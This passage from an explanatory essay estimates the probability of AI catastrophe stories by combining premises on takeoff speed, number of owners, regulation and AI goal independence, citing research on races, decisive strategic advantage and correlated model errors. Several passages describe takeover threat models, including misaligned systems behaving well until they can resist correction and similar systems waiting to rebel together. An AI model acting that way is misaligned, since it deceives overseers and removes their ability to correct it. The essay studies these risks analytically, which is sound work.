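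More information about combinations can narrow the range considerably. In one four-stage system, Bhardwaj and colleagues increased the number of statistics about the agents' joint behaviour from ten to fourteen. This narrowed the range of possible reliabilities by 85.7 per cent and raised the guaranteed minimum from about 25 to 41 per cent. They measured those statistics by running the system repeatedly. Nobody can do that with the future of AI, so the extra information has to come from arguments about why one premise would make another more or less likely.

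### Common causes

A common cause is a background fact that makes several premises true or false together. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. Each of the four premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true in the first world and a 20 per cent chance in the second, and the premises are independent within each world. Averaged over both worlds, each premise has a probability of 50 per cent, and multiplying these four probabilities gives 6.25 per cent. But the chance that all four premises are true is 41 per cent in the first world and 0.16 per cent in the second, so the joint probability is the average of the two, about 20.6 per cent, which is more than three times as high.

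The joint probability rises because each true premise is evidence that we are in the favourable world. That world starts with a 50 per cent chance, which goes up to 80 per cent after one premise turns out to be true and 94 per cent after two. The conditional probabilities in the chain rule therefore go up too, from 50 per cent for the first premise to 68, 76 and 79 per cent for the others. Their product is again 20.6 per cent.

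The size of the effect depends on how different the two worlds are.

| Probability of each premise in the two worlds | Joint probability of all four |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 6.25% |
| 60% and 40% | 7.8% |
| 70% and 30% | 12.4% |
| 80% and 20% | 20.6% |
| 90% and 10% | 32.8% |

A weak common cause makes little difference to the joint probability, so anyone arguing for a much higher one has to show that the common cause is strong, not just that it exists.

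A common cause can also lower the joint probability. Suppose that in one of the two equally likely worlds A and B each have a probability of 80 per cent and C and D each have 20 per cent, with the figures reversed in the other. Every marginal is still 50 per cent, but the joint probability falls to about 2.6 per cent. In the extreme case, two premises exclude each other. A story that required one company to control all advanced AI and several AI companies to undercut one another would have a probability of zero, even if each condition had a 50 per cent chance.

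Bhardwaj and colleagues' main experiment illustrates how strong a common cause can be. They had two AI agents work in sequence and recorded when each broke the rules of its task, across 18,000 tasks. When both agents were copies of the same model, they failed together on 90 per cent of the tasks on which at least one failed. If two independent agents each failed half the time, that figure would be a third. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced the correlation significantly, but choosing that model from another company made no clear further difference. The experiment measured small failures on set tasks, so it doesn't supply a number for any of the four premises, but it shows how badly multiplication can underestimate the chance that two similar systems fail together.

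Even a rare common cause can matter if the individual failures are also rare. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, describes two protective barriers that might fail separately or from a shared cause. If each barrier has a 1 per cent chance of failing on its own, and the failures are independent, both fail 0.01 per cent of the time. Adding a shared fault with a probability of 0.1 per cent raises this to about 0.11 per cent, eleven times as high. The same calculation applies to the premise of weak regulation if dangerous systems reach the public only when several safeguards fail. For example, two inspectors who rely on the same faulty test give less protection than one would expect from their separate records.

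### Checking the order

The chain rule gives the same answer whichever premise comes first, because the futures with both many owners and a slow takeoff are the same whether we start by picking out those with many owners or those with a slow takeoff. This holds even if one premise causes the other. We can ask how likely a slow takeoff is given many owners, even if takeoff speed affects the number of owners and not the reverse.

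Estimating the premises again in a different order is therefore a good way to find mistakes. Suppose an analyst gives a slow takeoff a probability of 60 per cent, and many owners a probability of 80 per cent if takeoff is slow. The chance of both is 48 per cent. The analyst then starts with many owners, gives them a probability of 50 per cent, and gives a slow takeoff a probability of 70 per cent if there are many owners. The chance of both is now 35 per cent, so at least one of the four estimates has to change.

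The figures may also imply too low a chance of many owners if takeoff is fast. If 48 futures out of 100 have both many owners and a slow takeoff, and only 50 have many owners, then just two have many owners and a fast takeoff. Since 40 of the 100 futures have a fast takeoff, the chance of many owners given a fast takeoff is only 5 per cent. If the analyst thinks this chance is really 30 per cent, the overall probability of many owners must be 60 per cent, and the chance of a slow takeoff given many owners must be 80 per cent. Both orders then give 48 per cent.

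Four premises have 24 possible orders. Trying them all would be tedious, and the wording of a premise often makes some orders much easier to judge than others. Trying even one alternative order can expose a contradiction, as long as the analyst makes the new estimates without working backwards from the old answer.

An analyst who bets on contradictory estimates can also be certain to lose money. Someone who will pay 48 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if both premises come true, and will sell the same ticket for 35 cents, loses 13 cents on every pair of trades. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used guaranteed profits of this kind to measure contradictions in AI forecasts. Its ten checks included the chain rule for two and three events, the upper and lower bounds, and the rule that a more specific event can't be more likely than a more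 general one.

Paleka and colleagues found that among forecasters based on 2024 models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9 on some checks. But when they built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions, its accuracy did not improve. So an analyst who adjusts the estimates until both orders agree may still have the wrong joint probability.

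### From the story to the total risk

The joint probability of the four premises, even if calculated correctly, is not the probability of failure, because people could keep control if all four were true and could lose it if one were false.

The total risk is a sum over these worlds. If S means that the story's conditions hold and F means failure:

P(F) = P(S) × P(F | S) + P(not S) × P(F | not S)

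Suppose the story's conditions have a 10 per cent chance of holding, and failure has a 50 per cent chance if they hold and a 20 per cent chance if they don't. Futures where the conditions hold contribute 10 per cent of 50 per cent, or 5 percentage points, to the total risk of failure. Futures where they don't hold contribute 90 per cent of 20 per cent, or 18 points. The total risk is 23 per cent, so someone who calculated only the story's part would miss more than three-quarters of it.

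If people prevented the story's conditions, the total risk might fall only from 23 to 20 per cent, rather than by the full 5 points, because those futures would become more like the others and might also have a 20 per cent chance of failure. Making the conditions less dangerous could reduce the risk more. If people could make failure impossible whenever the conditions held, the full 5 points would disappear.

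Sienicki and Sienicki also require this kind of sum. They divide permanent disasters into those that involve a specified catastrophe and those that don't, and say an analyst may leave out the second group only by explicitly assuming its probability is zero. Gradual disempowerment could belong to that group. Carlsmith's six premises give about 5 per cent, and he adds perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all of them, though he calls this adjustment "especially unprincipled".

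A sum is also the right way to handle a premise that affects the probability of failure but isn't necessary for it. Slow takeoff is an example in most of Christiano's and Critch's stories. Suppose slow takeoff has a 70 per cent chance, and failure has a 10 per cent chance if takeoff is slow and a 30 per cent chance if it is fast. Slow takeoff then contributes 7 percentage points and fast takeoff 9, for a total of 16 per cent. Treating slow takeoff as a requirement would omit the 9 points from fast takeoff, the more dangerous case.

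Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give a published example with two routes to disaster. Their model uses the probability that AI able to outperform people at every economically valuable task arrives within some period (p₁), that it then takes over important decisions (p₂), and that its goals are misaligned (p₃). They add a fourth probability for an AI that is aligned at first but can't correct its goals when circumstances change (p₄). The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is:

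P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50 per cent, immediate misalignment contributes 12.5 percentage points and later misalignment contributes 6.25, for a total of about 19 per cent. Multiplying the four numbers would give just 6.25 per cent, because it would treat disaster as requiring both kinds of misalignment.

Very different assumptions can produce nearly the same total. Growiec and Prettner also get about 20 per cent, but they assume such AI will certainly arrive, and they put takeover at 30 per cent, initial misalignment at 30 per cent and later misalignment at 50 per cent. They stress that these inputs are only illustrations. Their total also leaves out any existential risk from AI that doesn't involve an AI takeover, and they acknowledge that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to it.

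*AI doom is not only disjunctive* applies a similar idea to a series of projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. For the first project, it multiplies four conditional probabilities: 35 per cent that the AI has incentives to take over, 25 per cent that people fail to align it, 75 per cent that it has access to the outside world, and 80 per cent that it has enough power to cause disaster. The result is 5.25 per cent, but the essay's overall estimate is about 25 per cent because people will probably build many such systems and any one of them could cause disaster.

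If every project carried the same independent risk, five or six would be enough to bring the total risk to 25 per cent. But according to the essay, later projects are likely to be safer and the projects' outcomes are likely to be highly correlated, and both would slow the rise in total risk. In the extreme case where all the projects succeed or fail together, the total risk stays at the original 5.25 per cent however many are built.

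The same future can also fit more than one story. Of the four listed premises, the Production Web needs the same ones as gradual disempowerment, except for slow takeoff. Judged by these premises alone, every future that meets the conditions for gradual disempowerment also meets those for the Production Web, so adding the two probabilities would count the shared futures twice. An analyst can avoid this by first dividing the futures into groups that don't overlap, such as slow takeoffs with many owners and fast takeoffs with many owners, and then estimating the chance of failure in each group.

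### Why detail makes a story less likely

Each added detail lowers a story's probability or leaves it unchanged, because every future that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. This is why Christiano can think any detailed catastrophe story is very unlikely and still take the general danger seriously.

Critch describes two versions of the Production Web, one with automated banks and one without. Suppose the story's general conditions have a 10 per cent chance, each version accounts for half of that, and failure has a 50 per cent chance in both. Each version then contributes 2.5 percentage points of risk, for a total of 5. Five such details, each with two equally likely possibilities, would divide the story into 32 versions. Each would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of occurring, but the total risk would still be 5 per cent.

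The total does change if the extra detail is an obstacle the analyst overlooked. Suppose the analyst put the chance of failure under the story's conditions at 50 per cent but forgot about a warning system. If the system has a 40 per cent chance of working, and always prevents the disaster when it works, the chance of failure under those conditions drops to 30 per cent. The story then contributes 3 percentage points instead of 5, and the total risk falls from 23 to 21 per cent.

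## Takeoff speed, number of owners and regulation

To use the chain rule, an analyst has to know how the premises affect one another. A slow takeoff probably makes many owners more likely and weak regulation less likely, and having many owners probably makes weak regulation more likely. Each of these effects is at least partly offset by others, and nobody has measured how strong any of them are.

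### Speed and the number of owners

Suppose one company is a year ahead of its rivals when AI makes research 100 times faster. How much that lead matters depends on whether rivals can also catch up faster. If they still need a year to copy the leader's work, hire its staff or steal its designs, the leader can make a century of progress at today's pace before they catch up. If those methods also become 100 times faster, rivals close the gap in under four days, and keeping a one-year lead is as hard as keeping a hundred-year lead would be today.

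*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), part of the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, argues that a faster takeoff would accelerate AI development more than the rest of the economy, and especially more than human society. Leading projects could then stay ahead more easily, so a faster takeoff tends to leave advanced AI with fewer owners, though how many fewer is highly uncertain.

The network has no direct link from speed to the number of leading projects, because even explosive progress could accelerate every project equally. Speed affects the number indirectly, through imitation and secrecy. Imitation is often easier than invention, which helps laggards, but in a fast takeoff a leader may pull away before they can imitate it. A leader also has more reason to keep a discovery secret if it gains more from using the discovery in its own research than from selling it, which is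 more likely when research feeds quickly into further research. The number of leading projects also depends on factors that have little to do with speed. For example, high fixed costs keep competitors out, while AI systems that can easily trade code and learned skills help them catch up.

A sudden jump in capabilities has a clearer effect on the number of owners, since one project will presumably make the jump first. A slow takeoff by definition has no such jump, which is probably the best reason to expect it to produce many owners. The effect of fast growth without a jump is less clear. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* summarises the economist Robin Hanson as expecting an economy that doubles every few weeks or months, with advanced AI still spread among many systems.

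#### When can the leader disarm everyone else?

The polarity problem draft, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, asks whether the first powerful AI system could disable the second before it can defend itself. In their simplest model, the answer depends on how long the leader takes to prepare an attack, how long the other system takes to prepare a defence, and how far behind it started. The outcome is unipolar if:

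attack time < lag + defence time

They give examples in which all three times are uncertain. If we read their figures as days, a unipolar outcome is almost certain when the lag averages 60 days, the attack time 6 days and the defence time 3 days. The probability of that outcome is about 0.3 per cent when the lag averages 15 days, the attack time 30 days and the defence time 3 days.

The length of the takeoff doesn't appear in the formula because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that both systems take equally long to go from first existing to being able to attack or defend, so this period cancels out. But takeoff speed can still change the other quantities. If everything becomes ten times faster, the attack time, lag and defence time shrink together and the winner stays the same. If AI cuts the attack time from 30 days to 10 while the lag stays at 15 and the defence time at 3, the leader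 can now win. As with the value of a one-year lead, the outcome depends on whether AI speeds up the leader's work more than its rivals' ability to catch up.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag to be shorter if there are more projects and longer if capability jumps suddenly. More projects also make an attack less attractive, because the leader has to defeat every rival and may not know that it is the leader. A world that begins with many comparable systems is therefore more likely to stay that way. They also cite research suggesting that small investments in cybersecurity favour attackers, because a defender who finds one weakness has probably missed the one the attacker found. Larger investments may favour defenders, who can eventually fix most of the weaknesses. A slow takeoff would give defenders more time to make those investments, although attackers could use the time too.

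#### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

A slow takeoff could still produce a single winner. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, but saw at least a 30 per cent chance that one project or one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

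He starts with military history, claiming that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did.

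To explain how a project could keep such a lead, Kokotajlo imagines that every project can use all public innovations plus any private ones it has hoarded. The project with the biggest hoard innovates fastest and gets further ahead, even if the rest of the world produces more innovations in total. He expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they depend on people and institutions that won't have changed much. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build a bomb. Investors might also support an AI company through years of losses, so it wouldn't have to reveal its methods by selling products.

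In his example, the leader's advantage shrinks to six months, which he says would equal 15 to 150 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. For that, progress would have to be 30 to 300 times faster than it was then. At the 10 to 100 times he started with, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, which might be well short of the 30 years he thinks sufficient.

Kokotajlo later withdrew a more important part of the argument. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers 30 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If both projects start discovering ideas ten times as fast, the rival needs less than four months to find those 90, and the leader needs a lead of 900 ideas to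 be three years ahead again.

If every project kept all its ideas secret, the leader would keep the same lead in time while its lead in ideas grew. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. But a leader probably gets most of its ideas from public research, which helps its rivals just as much. In that case, he writes, keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

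Kokotajlo still believes that shorter leads become decisive as progress accelerates, and that leads of a few months to three years are fairly common. He also thinks a company that did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. It could gain control of a government through lobbying and activism, so it might not need to defeat one. Christiano accepts that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but does not expect this of a company. A single winner therefore seems much less likely after Kokotajlo's correction when many organisations contribute to progress, but the correction is less reassuring if research is already concentrated or a powerful state takes over the leading projects.

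#### Can more owners speed up the takeoff?

The number of owners can also affect the speed of takeoff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI research with a reproduction number like the one used for infectious diseases. The number rises with how much a small improvement in AI helps researchers make further improvements, and falls with how quickly those improvements become harder to find. Gains build on themselves when the number is above 1, and their effects fade when it is below 1.

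Several laboratories can have a combined reproduction number above 1 even if each is below 1 on its own. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own work and gains another 0.5 from the other's. A small improvement at both then leads to a further improvement 1.1 times as large after one round, so their progress accelerates, though neither laboratory's would alone.

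In one of Burtsev's simulations, laboratories that share much of their research take 2.8 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Closed laboratories take 6.1 years, despite putting in more research effort, and the gaps between them widen as each builds on its own gains. Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate these mechanisms, so these times aren't forecasts. But if the mechanism is real, sharing speeds up takeoff while keeping more owners competitive, and secrecy does the opposite. That would weaken the usual link between slow takeoff and many owners.

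On balance, a slower takeoff probably still makes more owners likely, mainly because it excludes the sudden jumps that would favour one project. Among takeoffs without a jump, it is much less clear that one lasting ten years would have more owners than one lasting two years.

### Speed and regulation

Regulation takes time. Researchers have to learn which precautions work, companies and governments have to accept them, and then someone has to turn them into standards, laws and perhaps a treaty. A takeoff lasting ten years might be long enough for all of this, while one lasting a few months almost certainly wouldn't be. A longer takeoff also leaves more time for small accidents that alarm the public, and companies that expect a public reaction have a reason to be careful before it happens.

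Regulation can slow the takeoff as well. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that political and regulatory constraints could substantially slow AI deployment even if the technical conditions for accelerating progress were met. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* also mentions that regulation and slow political processes could lengthen the economy's doubling time or even cause periods of stagnation.

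Burtsev's model suggests that rules would slow takeoff most by delaying the use of new AI models in research. Each improvement in AI takes time to feed back into research, which limits how fast progress can accelerate. If the reproduction number is 1.2 and the cycle takes six months, there are two cycles a year, so the effect of an extra improvement can grow by at most 44 per cent a year (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If safety tests lengthened the cycle to a year, the limit would be 20 per cent. The tests would have to take place before a company used a new model for its own research, because tests required only before public release could leave the company's internal cycle unchanged.

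A slow takeoff gives governments time to regulate, and strong regulation makes a slow takeoff more likely. Both effects make slow takeoff and weak regulation less likely to occur together. If they were the only effects, multiplying the marginal probabilities of the two premises would overestimate the chance that both are true.

But a slow takeoff also gives opposition to regulation time to grow. AI companies can become rich before their most dangerous systems exist, especially if investors anticipate their profits, and can spend some of that wealth on lobbying. Customers and public services start to depend on AI systems and resist attempts to withdraw them. As AI becomes more useful, more companies and countries join the competition, and each worries that stricter rules would make it fall behind. A small laboratory may agree to spend an extra 10 per cent on safety, but a trillion-dollar company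 with impatient shareholders could be much harder to persuade.

Dependence of this kind takes time to develop. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. A government that restricted AI in such an economy would meet less resistance than one that waited until hospitals, banks and armies relied on it, but it would also have less evidence that restrictions were needed.

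A slow takeoff could give governments plenty of time to act, but they might get no warning that they need to if AI systems learn to behave well until they are powerful enough to resist correction. Accidents could also make regulation worse if they destroy trust in public institutions or leave officials too busy dealing with the damage to prevent the next accident.

A takeoff may also seem slow from outside a laboratory when it is already fast inside. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between broad capabilities, which matter across the economy, and narrow ones, such as finding improvements to AI training. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without much immediate effect on most businesses. In Burtsev's model, improvements can start to build on themselves before anyone can tell the result from ordinary rapid progress. A law that took effect only after economic growth had visibly sped up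 might therefore come too late.

Slow takeoff probably still makes weak regulation somewhat less likely, since a very fast takeoff leaves governments almost no chance to respond. But it probably affects whether laws exist more than whether they work, and the premise is about whether they work. Even a large body of rules can fail, as it does in Christiano's 2021 story.

### Owners and regulation

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of a race between AI developers. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up to win. Safety, s, ranges from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That team's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability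 1 − s.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains a team little, but when µ is small, cutting corners can improve a team's chances a lot. The teams' enmity towards one another, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

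Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing its choice alone. The calculation is shortest when the n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting an equally careful rival win, so the expected benefit is xse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added x to the risk of disaster. The expected cost is therefore x/n. The benefit equals the cost when:

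s = µ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With µ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 50 per cent when there are two teams and 20 per cent when there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

The results change if teams know their own capability, or everyone's. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to compare the two-team and five-team cases when enmity is 0.5.

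| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

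In the model, which has no regulator, more competitors usually take fewer precautions. Weak regulation is therefore more dangerous when there are many owners, which affects the probability of failure when both premises are true. The model can't show whether having many owners leads to weak regulation, so it doesn't help estimate how often both will be true.

We could apply the model to regulation by treating the teams as countries and their safety levels as the strictness of their laws. More countries in the race would then usually mean weaker laws, because each would worry about losing to a less careful rival. An agreement could prevent this, but reaching one and checking compliance are likely to be harder with ten countries than with two. The danger also depends on enmity, so two hostile countries may regulate less than five friendly ones.

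This version fits a slow takeoff poorly. In the model, the race ends when the first team builds its AI, and that team's precautions alone determine whether there is a disaster. In a slow takeoff, many owners keep releasing systems for years. They can learn from one another's accidents and change their rules, and they would lose much less by coming second. A careless country that never took the lead could also cause a disaster, a possibility the model leaves out. The race model is therefore more useful for showing why competitors skimp on precautions than for estimating how many would do so over a long takeoff.

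In the model with five teams and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 1.3 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 22 per cent if all capabilities are public, because a leader takes more risks when it can see a rival close behind. A law that made companies publish their capabilities might therefore intensify the race, while confidential reports to a regulator might not. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can interfere with building trust and make agreements harder to reach.

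Regulation can also reduce the number of owners. Suppose a developer needs a licence, and the tests and paperwork cost $50 million. That is 1 per cent of a $5 billion budget but half of a $100 million one, so smaller developers may give up or sell to a larger company. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* mentions lobbying for such barriers as a way for leading companies to slow their competitors. If strict rules tend to leave fewer owners, then many owners and weak regulation will tend to occur together, even without a race between countries.

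However, rules that keep small companies out may do little to restrain large ones. Three companies can coordinate their lobbying more easily than fifty, and a government may regulate its only national AI champion lightly because it depends on the company for defence. The result would be few owners and weak regulation. There could also be more owners and stronger regulation, if competition law blocked mergers while other rules made all developers more careful.

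Overall, many owners and weak regulation are probably positively correlated. The correlation is likely stronger between countries, which have no government above them to enforce common rules, than within one country, where a regulator can require every company to take the same precautions.

### The premises in late 2026

The most direct evidence on takeoff speed concerns whether AI is accelerating AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of human researchers and computing power stopped growing. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and estimate that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. The actual increase since the launch of coding agents (AI systems that write and test software) has been about 9 per cent.

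The 15 per cent threshold comes from tracing how an improvement in AI algorithms feeds back into AI research. The cited estimates imply that doubling the algorithms' efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point raised research productivity by 15 per cent, those 4.5 points would nearly double it, while at 9 per cent a point they would raise it by about half. Further improvements also become harder to find, so the smaller increase isn't enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own.

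This suggests that AI progress has not yet become self-sustaining, but Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and say the 9 per cent figure has been rising. Much of the evidence is people's estimates of their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, gives a figure of roughly 4. The amount of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but research progress didn't necessarily rise as much.

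We couldn't predict the speed of a later takeoff even from an accurate measurement for 2026. Researchers might automate the remaining difficult parts of their work, which would strengthen the feedback, or a shortage of computing power, data or good research judgement might slow progress. Progress could also be rapid below the threshold if companies keep adding computers and staff, and a period of self-sustaining acceleration could end once the easier discoveries ran out. In Burtsev's simulations, going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years with no feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback he considers. Both figures depend on inputs he chose for illustration, and nobody has yet measured the real ones.

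There is less evidence about how many owners could stay near the front. In 2026, the system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed similar strengths and weaknesses. According to Cunningham and colleagues, such models generally did better than people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often failed at complex debugging. This is some evidence that at least two companies had comparable systems, but we can't tell from published results how many useful discoveries each company is hiding. Cunningham and colleagues list how fast algorithms are improving inside AI laboratories among the biggest unknowns.

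Today's gaps between companies would be hard to interpret even if we knew them exactly, because their importance depends on how fast research moves. A three-month lead may matter little at the present pace. If research became 100 times faster and rivals still needed three months to catch up, the same lead would equal 25 years of progress at today's pace. AI laboratories rely heavily on outside investment rather than revenue, which gives some support to Kokotajlo's worry about hoarding discoveries. A company with patient investors could keep a discovery secret for longer than one that had to sell it immediately. But investors might lose patience, or demand a product that competitors could study.

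In late 2026, the European Union has powers over general-purpose AI models, some US states have their own laws, and the White House has a voluntary accord with AI companies, which restrains them only as long as they choose to follow it. Binding laws can do more, but the premise of weak regulation depends on whether an authority would notice that a system was dangerous and keep it out of use, including inside the company that built it. A government might enforce its rules reliably when they only delay a product briefly, then abandon them when a rival country seems about to gain a military advantage. It might also become much stricter after a serious accident.

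## Independence of goals, and the four premises combined

AI systems with different owners can have independent goals, but they don't necessarily. If each system does what its owner wants, the systems' goals differ as much as their owners' goals do. But if developers all train their systems in much the same way, the systems may all pick up the same unintended goal.

### What makes systems alike

Developers usually start with a base model, a general-purpose system trained on a huge amount of text. They then fine-tune it, giving it a shorter round of training for particular tasks or kinds of behaviour. When companies fine-tune the same base model, their systems share whatever it learned. Even companies with separate base models may train them on much the same text and copy methods that worked for a rival.

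In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that most advanced AI systems would probably be similar, and in particular about equally well aligned. He reasoned that training the first advanced system would take far more computing power than running it, so its developer would be able to run many copies, and most organisations would find it cheaper to license one than to train their own. Some would compete anyway, such as a state that didn't want to depend on a foreign supplier, but a failed training run would be so expensive that they would probably copy the method that had already worked. Developers would also use existing systems to help build the next ones, which would pass on the similarities. Smaller and more reckless developers would eventually be able to afford a system like the first one, but Hubinger expected the leaders to be so far ahead by then that these late systems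 would pose little danger to humanity.

He thought all this could easily happen in a slow takeoff with many owners. If he is right, people with aligned AI are unlikely to face a coalition of misaligned AI, because nearly all systems will be aligned or nearly all will be misaligned. Similar systems would also find it easy to cooperate. Misaligned ones could wait and rebel together, so people might never get a warning from an early, failed attempt.

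Another researcher replied that the systems might share algorithms but not fine-tuning data, and that fine-tuning could affect how well aligned each system is. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough to do every job its users need, fine-tuning mostly directs it towards a particular job without changing any underlying goal. His answer assumes that future systems will have a fairly stable goal underlying their various tasks, which he was unsure about.

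The same critic pointed out that humans are built alike and still fail to cooperate. Even exact copies can come into conflict if each one's goal refers to itself. For example, if two copies each learn from training to want control of a power station for themselves, only one can succeed. Owners can also set copies against one another, as when a buyer and a seller use the same model to negotiate a price. Hubinger accepted that aligned systems would inherit their owners' conflicts, but he expected bargaining between aligned systems to be much less risky than bargaining with misaligned AI.

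### Do different developers' models make the same mistakes?

Nobody can read a model's goals directly, so most of the evidence on how similar models are concerns their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of language models' published answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

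| Set of questions | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points on the HuggingFace questions and 2 points on Helm, so most of the agreement came from something else. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

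They also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but the gap is large for firms that supposedly made their own decisions.

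Comparisons like these have to allow for accuracy, because two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that subtracts this expected agreement, counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and accounts for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

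Question difficulty could explain some of this. If every model gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, their errors will look correlated even if the models have nothing else in common. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty wasn't a major cause. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) is less conclusive. It reanalysed the two sets of questions Kim and colleagues used, this time estimating each question's difficulty. Much of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

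But Jo and colleagues could estimate a question's difficulty only from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it count as hard, and the results don't show the blind spot. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the errors seemed unrelated, and the correlation appeared only after they added other companies' models for comparison. They couldn't say which explanation was right for Helm. In the HuggingFace data, they found two clusters of models that matched the models' makers and families, not their accuracy or best subjects, so they concluded that at least some of the similarity there was real.

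More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with a trusted answer. The three models come from three companies, and each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is:

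n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Among all the leading models tested, the correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models, so choosing a second developer added no visible independence.

To get around the problem of estimating difficulty, Hossain and colleagues also measured it with a separate group of weaker models. The correlation among the leading models barely changed (from 0.465 to 0.467). That is fairly good evidence that difficulty doesn't explain all of the correlation, although this measure would miss questions that are hard only for strong models. The researchers did not identify the cause. In a small experiment, one common fine-tuning method slightly lowered the correlation among three weaker models, so that method alone probably isn't responsible.

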